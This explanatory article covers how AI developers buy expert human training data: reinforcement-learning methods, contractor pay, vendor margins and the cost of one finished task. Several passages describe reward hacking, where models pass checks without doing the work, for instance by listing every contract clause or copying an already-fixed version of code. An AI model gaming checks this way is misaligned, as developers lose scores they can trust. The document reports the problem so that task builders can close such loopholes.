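# How the price of expert work shapes which skills AI models learn

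## How do AI models learn skills from paid human work?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn part of what they can do from people whom AI companies pay to teach them. These people write worked examples, judge the models' answers, and create problems with a way to grade the solutions. Some are general crowd workers, and others are doctors, lawyers, programmers or other professionals. Many work through data vendors, companies that recruit people and sell their training material to AI developers. The cost of teaching a model varies by skill, because a surgeon's hour costs more than a crowd worker's and some kinds of work take many more hours to teach and grade than others.

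Paid human work comes late in a model's training, after pre-training. In pre-training, a program runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, mostly in English and Chinese and all from web pages and e-books. Nobody wrote that text to train a model. A model can learn a good deal of medicine, law and programming from such text, but it does not reliably learn to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the training goal, because predicting how a web page continues differs from following an instruction helpfully and safely.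 Developers address this in post-training, the later stage in which they teach a model particular skills and behaviour.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and tasks

Paid work enters post-training in three forms. The simplest is the demonstration, in which a person receives a prompt and writes the answer that a good model would give. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to predict that answer, much as it learned to predict text in pre-training. The demonstrations for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues built on GPT-3, covered about 13,000 prompts. The drawback is that each demonstration takes as much time as doing the work itself. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that imitation limits a model to the standard of the people it imitates, and that people's written answers often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them.

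A preference comparison asks less of the person, who only has to decide which of two model answers is better. But a model in training produces far more answers than people could ever read, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict the human verdict. In the InstructGPT project, each worker ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and training adjusts it until the scores fit the recorded choices under this rule:

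$$P(\text{person prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a person should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer scores two points higher, a person should prefer it about 88% of the time. The InstructGPT reward model learned to assign these scores from people's rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. It then scored the language model's answers to 31,000 more prompts for which people had supplied no judgments.

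A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgments can score any number of answers, but its scores are only as good as its imitation of those judgments. The InstructGPT workers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data is noisy from the start. A model that trains for long against a reward model also tends to find answers that score well without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the reason for not using reward models for mathematics and code at all. Preference training can also be done without a reward model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) describe the typical recipe as demonstrations followed by preference training, and give the example of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the model directly on comparisons between answers.

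The third form is the task, a problem with a way to score answers to it. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, collected accounts from 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build tasks. One of their examples is a software project with a bug, where the model has to change the code until a set of tests passes. Another is a copy of a spreadsheet program, where the model has to build a table of revenue by region and a program compares the result with a reference solution. The simulated software is called the environment, and researchers call each attempt at the task a "rollout". A program that scores the answer is called an automatic check, and its score is called a verifiable reward. When no program can score the answer, developers often use another language model as the judge, commonly with a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert has written.

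An expert who sets a task has to define what counts as success but, unlike one who writes a demonstration, doesn't have to show how to achieve it. Barber and Denain's interviewees estimate that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to create. That is still expensive, but the model can attempt the same task repeatedly.

### How scored attempts change the model

The method that turns scores into skill is reinforcement learning. One round of the version that DeepSeek made popular goes like this:

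1. The model attempts the same task several times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The check scores every attempt, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. A program compares each score with the average of the group. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens of attempts with a negative advantage less probable.
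5. The adjusted model moves on to the next tasks.

The formula for the third step comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, which named the method Group Relative Policy Optimization:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Older methods estimated the expected score with an additional model, often about as large as the one being trained. Using the group average instead makes that additional model unnecessary. The formula also works with scores from any source. For example, *DeepSeekMath* took 64 attempts per question and scored them with a reward model instead of an answer key.

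Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and two pass. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. The two passes lie 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} \approx 0.433$$

A pass therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight under the root, which gives +1.62 and −0.54 and changes nothing important.) The same arithmetic for other results:

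| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Sum of all advantages, ignoring signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. The last column shows roughly how much the task contributes to the update, which is most when half the attempts pass.

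The top and bottom rows matter most for anyone buying tasks. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the weights don't change. The developer has paid for the computing, but the model learns nothing because the attempts all scored the same. Such results are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times before any of this training. The attempts were all right or all wrong on 51.4% of the problems.

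For a task with pass rate $p$, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, the chance that $G$ attempts all get the same score is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. When this happens, the model learns nothing from them. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance is about 85% with eight attempts. It falls to about 27% with 64 attempts, which take eight times as much computation. This helps explain what buyers ask for. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. A task's usefulness therefore depends partly on the model, and a newer model may learn nothing from a task that an expert wrote for its predecessor.

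Developers can also filter tasks during training. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a system that discards every group of answers that all received the same score, and keeps generating until it has a full batch of groups with mixed scores. This step, the last in a series of changes, raised the model's score on a US mathematics competition from 42 to 50 points. It doesn't help with tasks the model can never solve, because this kind of reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. The training therefore depends heavily on what the model learned in pre-training.

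### From contractors to automatic checks

When OpenAI made InstructGPT, it hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a test of how well they spotted harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. The contractors did general work, such as brainstorming, rewriting, summaries and short stories. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on their work, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Anthropic used a similar workforce. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data, reports that Anthropic's 2022 comparisons of model answers came mainly from US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chosen partly because they were prolific, and later from workers on Upwork.

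As models improved, laypeople's judgments of their answers became less useful, and vendors began to recruit people with credentials. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* reports this change at Scale AI, Toloka and Turing, and quotes the chief executive of Turing, which sells such work. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses records from another vendor, micro1, on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. Journalists also train models, and Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the job as editorial work, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate. The experts have not replaced the older workforce. Most of the labour behind AI is still done by underpaid people completing small tasks on online platforms, according to *Data Work in Egypt*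 (2026).

The public shift to verifiable rewards began in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 exams of the same US mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one try at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not describe the training problems in the announcement, but Barber and Denain describe them as mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. People who compared a preview version of o1 with GPT-4o for OpenAI clearly preferred o1 for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some tasks in ordinary language.

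Two open projects then showed how such training can work. One, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and replaced the reward model with a function that tests whether an answer is correct. It used an older algorithm, not the group formula. Its roughly 30,000 prompts covered mathematics and instructions that a program can verify exactly. The team chose these areas because answers were fairly easy to verify, and left harder checks for later.

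DeepSeek went further two months later with R1-Zero, which it trained with reinforcement learning straight after pre-training, without any demonstrations. DeepSeek used answer keys to score the model's mathematics and test cases to score its code. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts that no person had to mark. The model's score on the competition that OpenAI had used rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. People had still written the questions and answers, and the pre-training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, but the hours of human work no longer grew with the number of attempts.

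*DeepSeek-R1* reports that a dependable reward is hard to build for some tasks, such as writing. For these tasks, the company had people annotate training examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. In the earlier InstructGPT work, Ouyang and colleagues observed a similar imbalance in public training datasets, which favoured tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted from its models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

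Besides being cheap to check, mathematics and code were plentiful in the pre-training text, and coding has a very large market. That makes it harder to say how much of their early advantage came from the price of the human work. Does training drift toward skills that take fewer expert hours to teach?

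## What do experts earn for training AI models?

An expert's hourly rate is the easiest part of the cost to find because vendors advertise it. In early December 2026, the median advertised rate was $50 an hour, with a typical range of $35 to $150, according to *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), the front page of AITraining.jobs, which gathers openings from 60 vendors' job boards. Recruiters offer some specialists much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists up to $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer. These hourly rates don't show what experts earn in total, because many contractors get fewer paid hours than they want and some also work unpaid hours.

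### Developers, vendors and contractors

AI developers usually pay experts through a vendor. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, and managers at data companies, for *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. In the pattern they described, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic finds that its model is weak at, say, chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. The vendor recruits them, often through a video interview with an AI, assigns the work, and delivers the results in batches. The contractors usually don't know whose model they are training, and their contracts forbid them to discuss the work.

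Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) compares the vendors' pitch to Uber's. Mercor started in 2023 as a jobs platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies, and moved into training data when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Handshake runs a job-search site for people early in their careers and now directs some of them to training work. Turing recruits software engineers, and micro1 screens applicants with an AI interviewer. Surge AI advertises that its workers include Supreme Court litigators and former McKinsey partners, while Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Scale reportedly lost customers when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that some of their business went to Mercor.

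There are dozens of vendors but few large customers. Dzieza counts about half a dozen AI companies that buy this material in bulk, under contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. According to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products.

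### Advertised rates by field

*AI Training Coding Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) gives a median advertised rate of $60 an hour for coding, with a typical range of $35 to $140. The site's combined median for law, medicine and finance is $80, with a range of $50 to $170. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, gives a median of $90 for mathematics and science, but only for roles open to US residents. The other medians cover all countries, so location may partly explain why mathematics appears to pay more than law and medicine.

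The differences between vendors in the same field are larger than the differences between fields. The rate card compares the median rate that each platform advertises:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Ratio | Platforms compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 | 11 |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 | 15 |
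| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10.0 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 | 18 |

Geography can't explain all of the difference in pay between platforms. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform still advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the typical kind of work. For law, medicine and finance combined, the ratio is 12.5, with Surge AI advertising $300 and Volga Partners $24.

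Broad categories are another part of the explanation. The site's law, medicine and finance category includes a micro1 listing for an *Independent Consultant/Entrepreneur, Sales, Marketing & Business Strategy*, at $40 to $120 an hour. Its coding category includes a job evaluating chat and search results for $15 to $38 an hour, so the $60 median for coding is not quite the median for programmers.

The site collects its data with a program that reads the vendors' public job boards every hour. The December rate card covers four weeks, and 3,988 open roles stated an hourly rate on the last day. This is much better than a handful of striking advertisements, but it has gaps:

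- Of 350 open coding roles, 54 state no hourly rate.
- Vendors also offer projects by email to people already on their books, and a public job board need not show these.
- Some listings are old. One AfterQuery advertisement for software engineers had been up for nine months, and nothing on the page shows whether AfterQuery is still hiring.
- The medians count advertised rates, not workers. An advertisement for one physicist can weigh as much as one that brings in thousands of people to tag videos.

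The last gap probably matters most, because the biggest projects can be among the worst paid. The site also earns commissions when people sign up through some of its links, which gives it a reason to make the work look attractive. However, it takes the rates from the vendors' postings.

### From the advertised rate to actual earnings

A rough calculation shows how far the hourly rate is from an income. In *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million a day* (2026), Brazeal and Shimozawa, who write for Mercor about its payment system, report that in May the company paid out over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week. The New York Times reported in August 2026 that 30,000 Mercor contractors were receiving over $4 million a day. Divided evenly, that is about $470 a week each in May and $930 in August. Average pay at Mercor is above $85 an hour according to Sacra's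 *Mercor*, a company profile by an analyst firm. At $85 an hour, the average contractor would have had about five and a half paid hours a week in May and 11 in August. (If the $85 leaves out the cheaper general work, the true average rate is lower and the hours are longer.)

Some people want part-time work. Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* is for 10 to 20 hours a week at $50 to $60 an hour, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) counts full-time employees with a side job among the workforce. But many of the people Dzieza interviewed depended on the money and couldn't get enough work.

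One of them, a former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya, took a Mercor project that she enjoyed and that paid well. Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. On her next project, managers announced new tasks at short notice and hundreds of people raced to claim them before they ran out. Her third project was nearly identical to the first, except that she also had to find prompts on which the model failed, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. She applied for dozens of projects and got three. People told Dzieza that contractors on Surge AI's work site often learn they have lost the job only when they log in and find no tasks.

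Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke with had seen demands rise and pay fall as a project went on. The managers' account of how AI developers buy data helps explain this. A developer orders a batch, pauses the project to see how the data affects the model, and then asks for something slightly different. The new instructions often make each task take longer, but the vendor has already quoted a price, so it cuts workers' pay rate or the time it allows for each task.

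Shortening the time turns an hourly rate into something close to a flat fee. At Mercor, monitoring software called Insightful recorded what contractors did on their computers, and the company could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. A television producer, called Chris in the article, saw people disappear from projects after they admitted to running over the target time. He began to switch the software off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when a task overran. A retail specialist's target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. If such a task still takes eight hours and the contractor bills only three and a half, an advertised $50 an hour becomes

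$$\frac{50 \times 3.5}{8} \approx 22 \text{ dollars an hour}$$

The specialist turned off the software and used chatbots to help write the tasks, which every vendor forbids. So the deadline may also have left the developer with less of the human expertise it was paying for. Other vendors openly pay a fixed amount per task. Hashlist, for instance, pays engineers for each accepted task, so they earn less per hour when a task takes longer.

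The largest pay cut in Dzieza's article was on a project for Meta, in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project early and invited the workers to a new one, which was the same job at $16 an hour, or 24% less. That is below the minimum wage in California and some other states, but people there kept working. Contractors also get no paid leave, health insurance, overtime pay or unemployment benefits, so $50 an hour is worth less to them than to an employee. In three class actions filed against Mercor in the six months before the article appeared, the plaintiffs argue that it controls its workers so closely that it should treat them as employees.

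These accounts come from people who agreed to talk, most under pseudonyms, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to. Other workers do well. Dzieza also met a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and a contractor quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* expected never to earn as much again. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. The bookkeeping had also been unreliable. Brazeal and Shimozawa write that project leads recorded finished tasks in a spreadsheet and issued bonuses by hand, which meant they could forget a bonus or mistype the amount.

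### The vendor's share

An AI developer pays considerably more than the contractor receives. Sacra estimates that contractors get 60 to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue, which leaves 30 to 40% for Mercor's costs and profit. In 2025, the blogger selinasstack put Mercor's share at about 35%. That share seems to have changed little since the company began. According to Contrary Research, Mercor kept roughly 30% of the $500 a week that its first client paid for a developer.

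Mercor's own figures fit these estimates. If the company paid out $2 million a day throughout the first half of 2026, contractors received about $362 million, or 59% of the $614 million in revenue that The Information reported. Mercor gave the daily figure as a minimum, and payouts were growing, so this is only a rough check.

The price of an hour to the developer is then

$$\text{price to the developer} = \frac{\text{contractor's rate}}{1 - \text{vendor's share}}$$

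When the vendor keeps 30 to 40% of what the developer pays, an hour that earns the contractor $85 costs the developer $121 to $142, and a $400 hour costs $571 to $667. The vendor spends its share on recruiting, project management and software. That share probably doesn't cover most of the checking, because reviewers are often contractors too and are paid from the other 60 to 70%.

Other vendors may divide the money differently. Braintrust, for example, advertises that contractors keep all of their pay, so it presumably adds its fee to the client's bill. If the client has a fixed budget, the worker earns about the same either way.

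### What sets the hourly rate

What experts earn probably depends most on what else they could do with the hour. A civil rights attorney with paying clients won't give them up for $50 an hour. When Katya considered leaving Mercor, her alternative was a minimum-wage job in a coffee shop. Economists call the lowest pay someone will accept for a job the reservation wage, and for busy professionals it is close to what their profession already pays.

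Credentials matter partly because a vendor can show them to a customer as evidence of skill before anyone has done any work. In its generalist listing, Mercor asks for a degree from a prestigious institution and pays about three times what it offered for tagging videos. Pay also depends on the worker's country. A micro1 ad for English-language experts in Nigeria offers $15 to $45 an hour, and a Braintrust ad for Vietnamese voice work offers $11. When AITraining.jobs includes roles in every country, the widest pay gap it finds between vendors in law, medicine and finance grows to 25 times, which the site attributes partly to where the two vendors hire.

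AI training work has grown while the job market for graduates has been poor, and layoffs leave people with worse alternatives. Handshake found in August 2025 that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26%. One person working for Mercor was an automotive journalist who had lost his job in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Futurism. Several of Dzieza's interviewees blamed AI for the loss of their earlier work. An illustrator in her fifties, who had lost 85% of her work in a year, found that the only openings matching her skills were for training AI.

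The small number of buyers also holds pay down. When only a few companies want a kind of work, workers who dislike an offer have few alternatives, so pay can settle well below what the work is worth to the buyer. Economists call this monopsony power. Secrecy adds to the buyers' power. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that contractors can't use their experience to bargain because they can't prove what they have done. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, pointed out that data vendors can also recruit wherever people will work for less, whereas Uber needs drivers who are in the city.

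Competition between vendors pushes pay up, at least at first. AITraining.jobs tracks 89 platforms, and a contractor can sign up with several. Former managers told Dzieza that new vendors tend to lure workers from established ones with better pay and treatment, but that conditions get worse as the vendors compete for the same few contracts. This could also explain some of the pay gaps in the table, since a vendor still building its workforce has to offer more than one with a queue of applicants. Nobody has measured how much each of these influences affects pay. The $16 project is the clearest evidence that workers' weak alternatives hold pay down, because the work stayed the same and thousands of people still turned up.

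### Will the high rates last?

Demand has grown quickly. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion in October 2026. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Advisor Perspectives in February that the company planned to expand its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". Three orders of magnitude would mean 30 million people. Demand has also shifted from laypeople to experts, and it may keep shifting toward rarer specialists. People who can still set a task that the model fails often have other well-paid work.

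Foody sells this labour and has an interest in the forecast. The forecast also covers only the number of contractors, not their pay, and recruiting on that scale would mean reaching people who accept much less than today's specialists. So far, the extra money doesn't seem to have gone to more people. Accounts from February, March, May and August 2026 all give about 30,000 contractors, while daily payouts roughly doubled between May and August. The published figures don't show whether contractors were working more hours, their average rate had risen, or the 30,000 was out of date.

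One reason to expect pay to fall is that the work itself erodes the expert's advantage over the model. One of Dzieza's interviewees, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had written three or four rubrics a week for a year. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he was lucky to finish one rubric a week. The project ended, and five months later he still had no work. By then vendors were asking for medical experts, teachers and human-resources managers. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who studies automation, warned Dzieza that if companies can play workers off against one another, there could be a race to the bottom in which each worker sells their data before someone else undercuts them. He suggested that workers may need organisations like unions that own the data collectively.

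Each view could be right about a different group of workers. Rates for practising surgeons or attorneys should hold steady as long as developers want their expertise and their professions pay well. Rates for general work, and for graduates in fields with few jobs, are more likely to fall, and the project whose rate dropped from $21 to $16 suggests that some were already falling in 2025. The overall median could stay at $50 even as these rates fall, if a larger share of advertised jobs is for specialists.

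### Pay and how hard a skill is to teach

An expert's hourly rate mostly reflects what they could earn elsewhere, rather than how hard their skill is for a model to learn. When Mercor cut the pay for tagging videos by 24%, the tagging became no easier for a model to learn. IXO pays lawyers seven times as much per hour as RWS does, but a model doesn't learn seven times as much from an hour of their work as a result.

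A doctor may charge a lot to explain something already covered in many of the textbooks a model was trained on. Dzieza quotes a recent advertisement for experts in North American teenage humour, a subject that pays almost nothing in any other job. These experts may well charge little per hour, but training a model could take many hours of their work because no program can test whether a joke is funny.

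## What does one finished training task cost?

A finished task costs an AI developer much more than its author is paid, because other people check the task, some drafts never reach the developer, and the vendor keeps part of the price. In the worked example below, a lawyer earns $560 for writing a task that costs the developer about $2,510.

### From draft to delivery

Suppose a vendor needs a legal task. A lawyer puts together a supply contract, a year of emails between the two companies, and a question about whether the buyer can cancel now and what it would owe. The lawyer also writes the correct answer and the criteria for scoring other answers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that software engineers usually build the environment, while lawyers, doctors or finance professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns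 a reward.

The draft then has to survive several checks. Vendors differ in how many they do and in what order, but a thorough process looks like this:

1. A second lawyer solves the task blind, with the contract, the emails and the question but without the answer. If the two lawyers agree, the answer is probably right and the question is probably clear.
2. If they disagree, a reviewer works out whether the author made a mistake, the solver made a mistake, or the question has two defensible answers. Unless the solver was at fault, the task goes back to its author.
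3. Engineers look for ways to get a high score without doing the work. If the check only looks for the right clause number, for example, a model could pass by listing every clause in the contract.
4. The vendor has a model attempt the task many times, to see that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named the third check as the most important. In software tasks, a model may search the web for the solution or find a later version of the same code in which somebody has already fixed the bug. One founder of a company that builds environments said closing such loopholes takes many rounds.

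The fourth check screens out tasks that would teach the model nothing. A task with a pass rate of zero may be very difficult or impossible, and a successful blind solve shows that it is possible. Some buyers will then accept the task, because a model may begin to pass it after training on easier ones. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30%.

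Luck also affects the result. If a model's true pass rate is 2%, even 128 attempts will all fail 8% of the time, and every further attempt adds to the computing bill. These bills can be large. According to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, Mercor says it spends three times as much on running models as on salaries. (That presumably leaves out what it pays contractors, and the models also do other jobs.)

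Buyers run their own tests after delivery. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese data industry, describes developers training a model with and without each vendor's data and permanently dropping vendors whose data doesn't help. These tests guard against poor work. In one case the article describes, vendors subcontracted a 5 million yuan order so many times that the last one received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. About 5% of the items were carefully made, and the rest were padding.

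Even tasks that people have already screened can be faulty. Human programmers vetted every problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems that developers used for years to compare models. OpenAI, which has stopped using the set, examined 138 of the problems and found substantial defects in 59.4% of them, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Those 138 may not be typical of the whole set, but the result suggests that one round of review is often not enough, even when a program does the scoring.

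### Why usable tasks take longer to write

A task author needs to find something the model usually gets wrong, which becomes harder as models improve. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to sketch an idea and try it on the model. If the model fails half of these ideas, the lawyer finds a usable one every two hours on average. If a newer model fails only one in ten, the search takes ten hours on average and costs five times as much at the same hourly rate.

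The linguist in Dzieza's investigation went from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, which shows how large this effect can be. If he was working the same hours, each rubric took him at least three times as long as before. He is one person in one field, but people who buy and sell the data describe something similar. Yunzhong He, who works on post-training at Scale AI, says in Silicon Valley 101's podcast interview *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (2026) that companies quickly collected the expert rubrics that were easy to get. Huxiu reports that a vendor who has covered one branch of law has to move to another for the next batch, because the customer won't pay for similar material twice.

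Vendors can save money by having authors test ideas on the model before anyone else sees them. That way, the vendor doesn't pay a second expert to solve a task that turns out to be too easy. The author still spends time searching for a hard enough idea, and the vendor may not pay for all of that time.

Contractors also use AI, although vendors forbid it. A researcher at one of the newer AI labs told Barber and Denain that it was hard to be sure contractors weren't just using language models. A chatbot can write a plausible legal task in seconds, but chatbots can probably already solve it. If the chatbot's answer contains a mistake, that mistake becomes part of the official answer, and the developer trains its model to repeat it.

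This also weakens the blind solve. Two lawyers working independently rarely make the same mistake, so their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right. If both consult the same chatbot, they may agree because they copied the same error. The vendor then needs further checks, such as monitoring software, interviews about how the author reached the answer, or a third expert.

Another option is to hire people full-time. He says that staff tend to be more capable, while contractors can be brought in at short notice but their quality is hard to guarantee. Z Finance reports that Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full-time. This could reduce the number of rejected tasks, but Handshake has to pay these experts even when no developer is ordering tasks.

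### Adding up the cost

The extra paid time that goes into reviewing, re-solving and correcting a task, on top of writing it, is its verification overhead. The price of a finished task also depends on how many tasks the vendor rejects, how much of the bill reaches the contractors, and what the environment costs:

$$\text{cost per accepted task} = \frac{(\text{writing hours} + \text{review hours}) \times \text{hourly rate}}{\text{share accepted} \times \text{share of bill paid to contractors}} + \frac{\text{environment cost}}{\text{number of tasks sharing it}}$$

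The accepted share is in the denominator because the vendor also pays for rejected tasks. If 60% of tasks are accepted, it pays for about 1.67 tasks for every one it delivers. The contractors' share is also in the denominator because the developer pays the vendor's margin as well as the contractors' wages.

In this example, which leaves out the cost of the environment, a lawyer at $140 an hour and a programmer at $60 each spend four hours writing a task. The legal task needs three hours of review because a second lawyer has to read the documents and solve it. The programming task needs only half an hour because software tests do most of the checking. In both cases, the vendor accepts 60% of tasks and pays contractors 65% of what it bills.

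$$\text{legal task: } \frac{(4 + 3) \times 140}{0.60 \times 0.65} \approx \$2{,}510 \qquad \text{programming task: } \frac{(4 + 0.5) \times 60}{0.60 \times 0.65} \approx \$690$$

The money goes to:

| Part of the price | Legal task | Programming task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the accepted task | $560 | $240 |
| Reviewing the accepted task | $420 | $30 |
| Writing and reviewing rejected tasks | $650 | $180 |
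| The vendor's share | $880 | $240 |
| Total | $2,510 | $690 |

The legal task costs 3.6 times as much. The lawyer's higher pay accounts for a factor of 2.3 (140/60), and the longer review for a factor of 1.6 (7/4.5). The other two assumptions don't affect the comparison, because they are the same for both tasks.

The 65% figure is fairly well supported. It lies in the middle of Sacra's estimate for Mercor, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The 60% acceptance rate and the hours are guesses. The lawyer's rate of $140 is on the high side, since it is close to what the best-paying platform typically advertises for legal work. At $80, the median for law, medicine and finance combined, the legal task would cost about $1,440, or 2.1 times as much as the programming task. Pay would then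 account for a factor of only 1.3, less than review would.

Half an hour may be too little time for the programmer's review, given the defects in SWE-bench Verified. With two hours of review, the programming task would cost about $920. But four hours may be far too much for writing it, because many software tasks don't have to be written from scratch. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that began with 450,000 code changes programmers had already made in public projects. It kept a change only if at least one software test failed before it, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, or 4.7%. Paying people to write all the candidates would have been prohibitively expensive at that acceptance rate, but here each rejected candidate used only a little computing.

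The formula also assumes that a rejected task takes as long as an accepted one, though a reviewer may need only ten minutes to spot a bad draft. And it assumes that the vendor pays for rejected work, but some vendors pay only for accepted tasks. Authors then bear the cost of rejected ones, at least until they refuse to work on those terms.

A developer can avoid the vendor's share by hiring experts directly. This would take $880 off the legal task, bringing it to about $1,630, but the developer would have to pay for recruitment and management itself. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team to collect human data, partly to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake.

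### The cost of the environment

The legal task above needs only a folder of documents, but other tasks need convincing copies of working software, which are expensive to build. Huxiu gives the example of a manager who asks for help arranging a trip to Shanghai to meet someone. The model has to search messages to find out whom the manager means, check the calendar and book travel, so the vendor has to build an email system, a calendar and a booking site that respond to whatever the model does. These must reset after each attempt, and attempts running at the same time mustn't interfere with one another. Vendors buy the files of failed companies to fill these systems with realistic records. One vendor, Humanlaya, looks for companies that had about 100 people at their peak.

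A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks, so the cost per task depends on how many the developer runs in it. With 300 tasks, the website copy adds about $67 to the cost of each and the Slack copy adds $1,000. The developer can also reuse the environment for later models. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, each a one-time purchase. Software tasks more often have their own environments, but these are relatively cheap to set up.

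A cheap environment can waste the money spent on the tasks inside it. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many vendors use AI to generate website copies that are too buggy to be useful. If the right button doesn't work, a model that presses it fails the task, and training then discourages the correct action.

### Published prices

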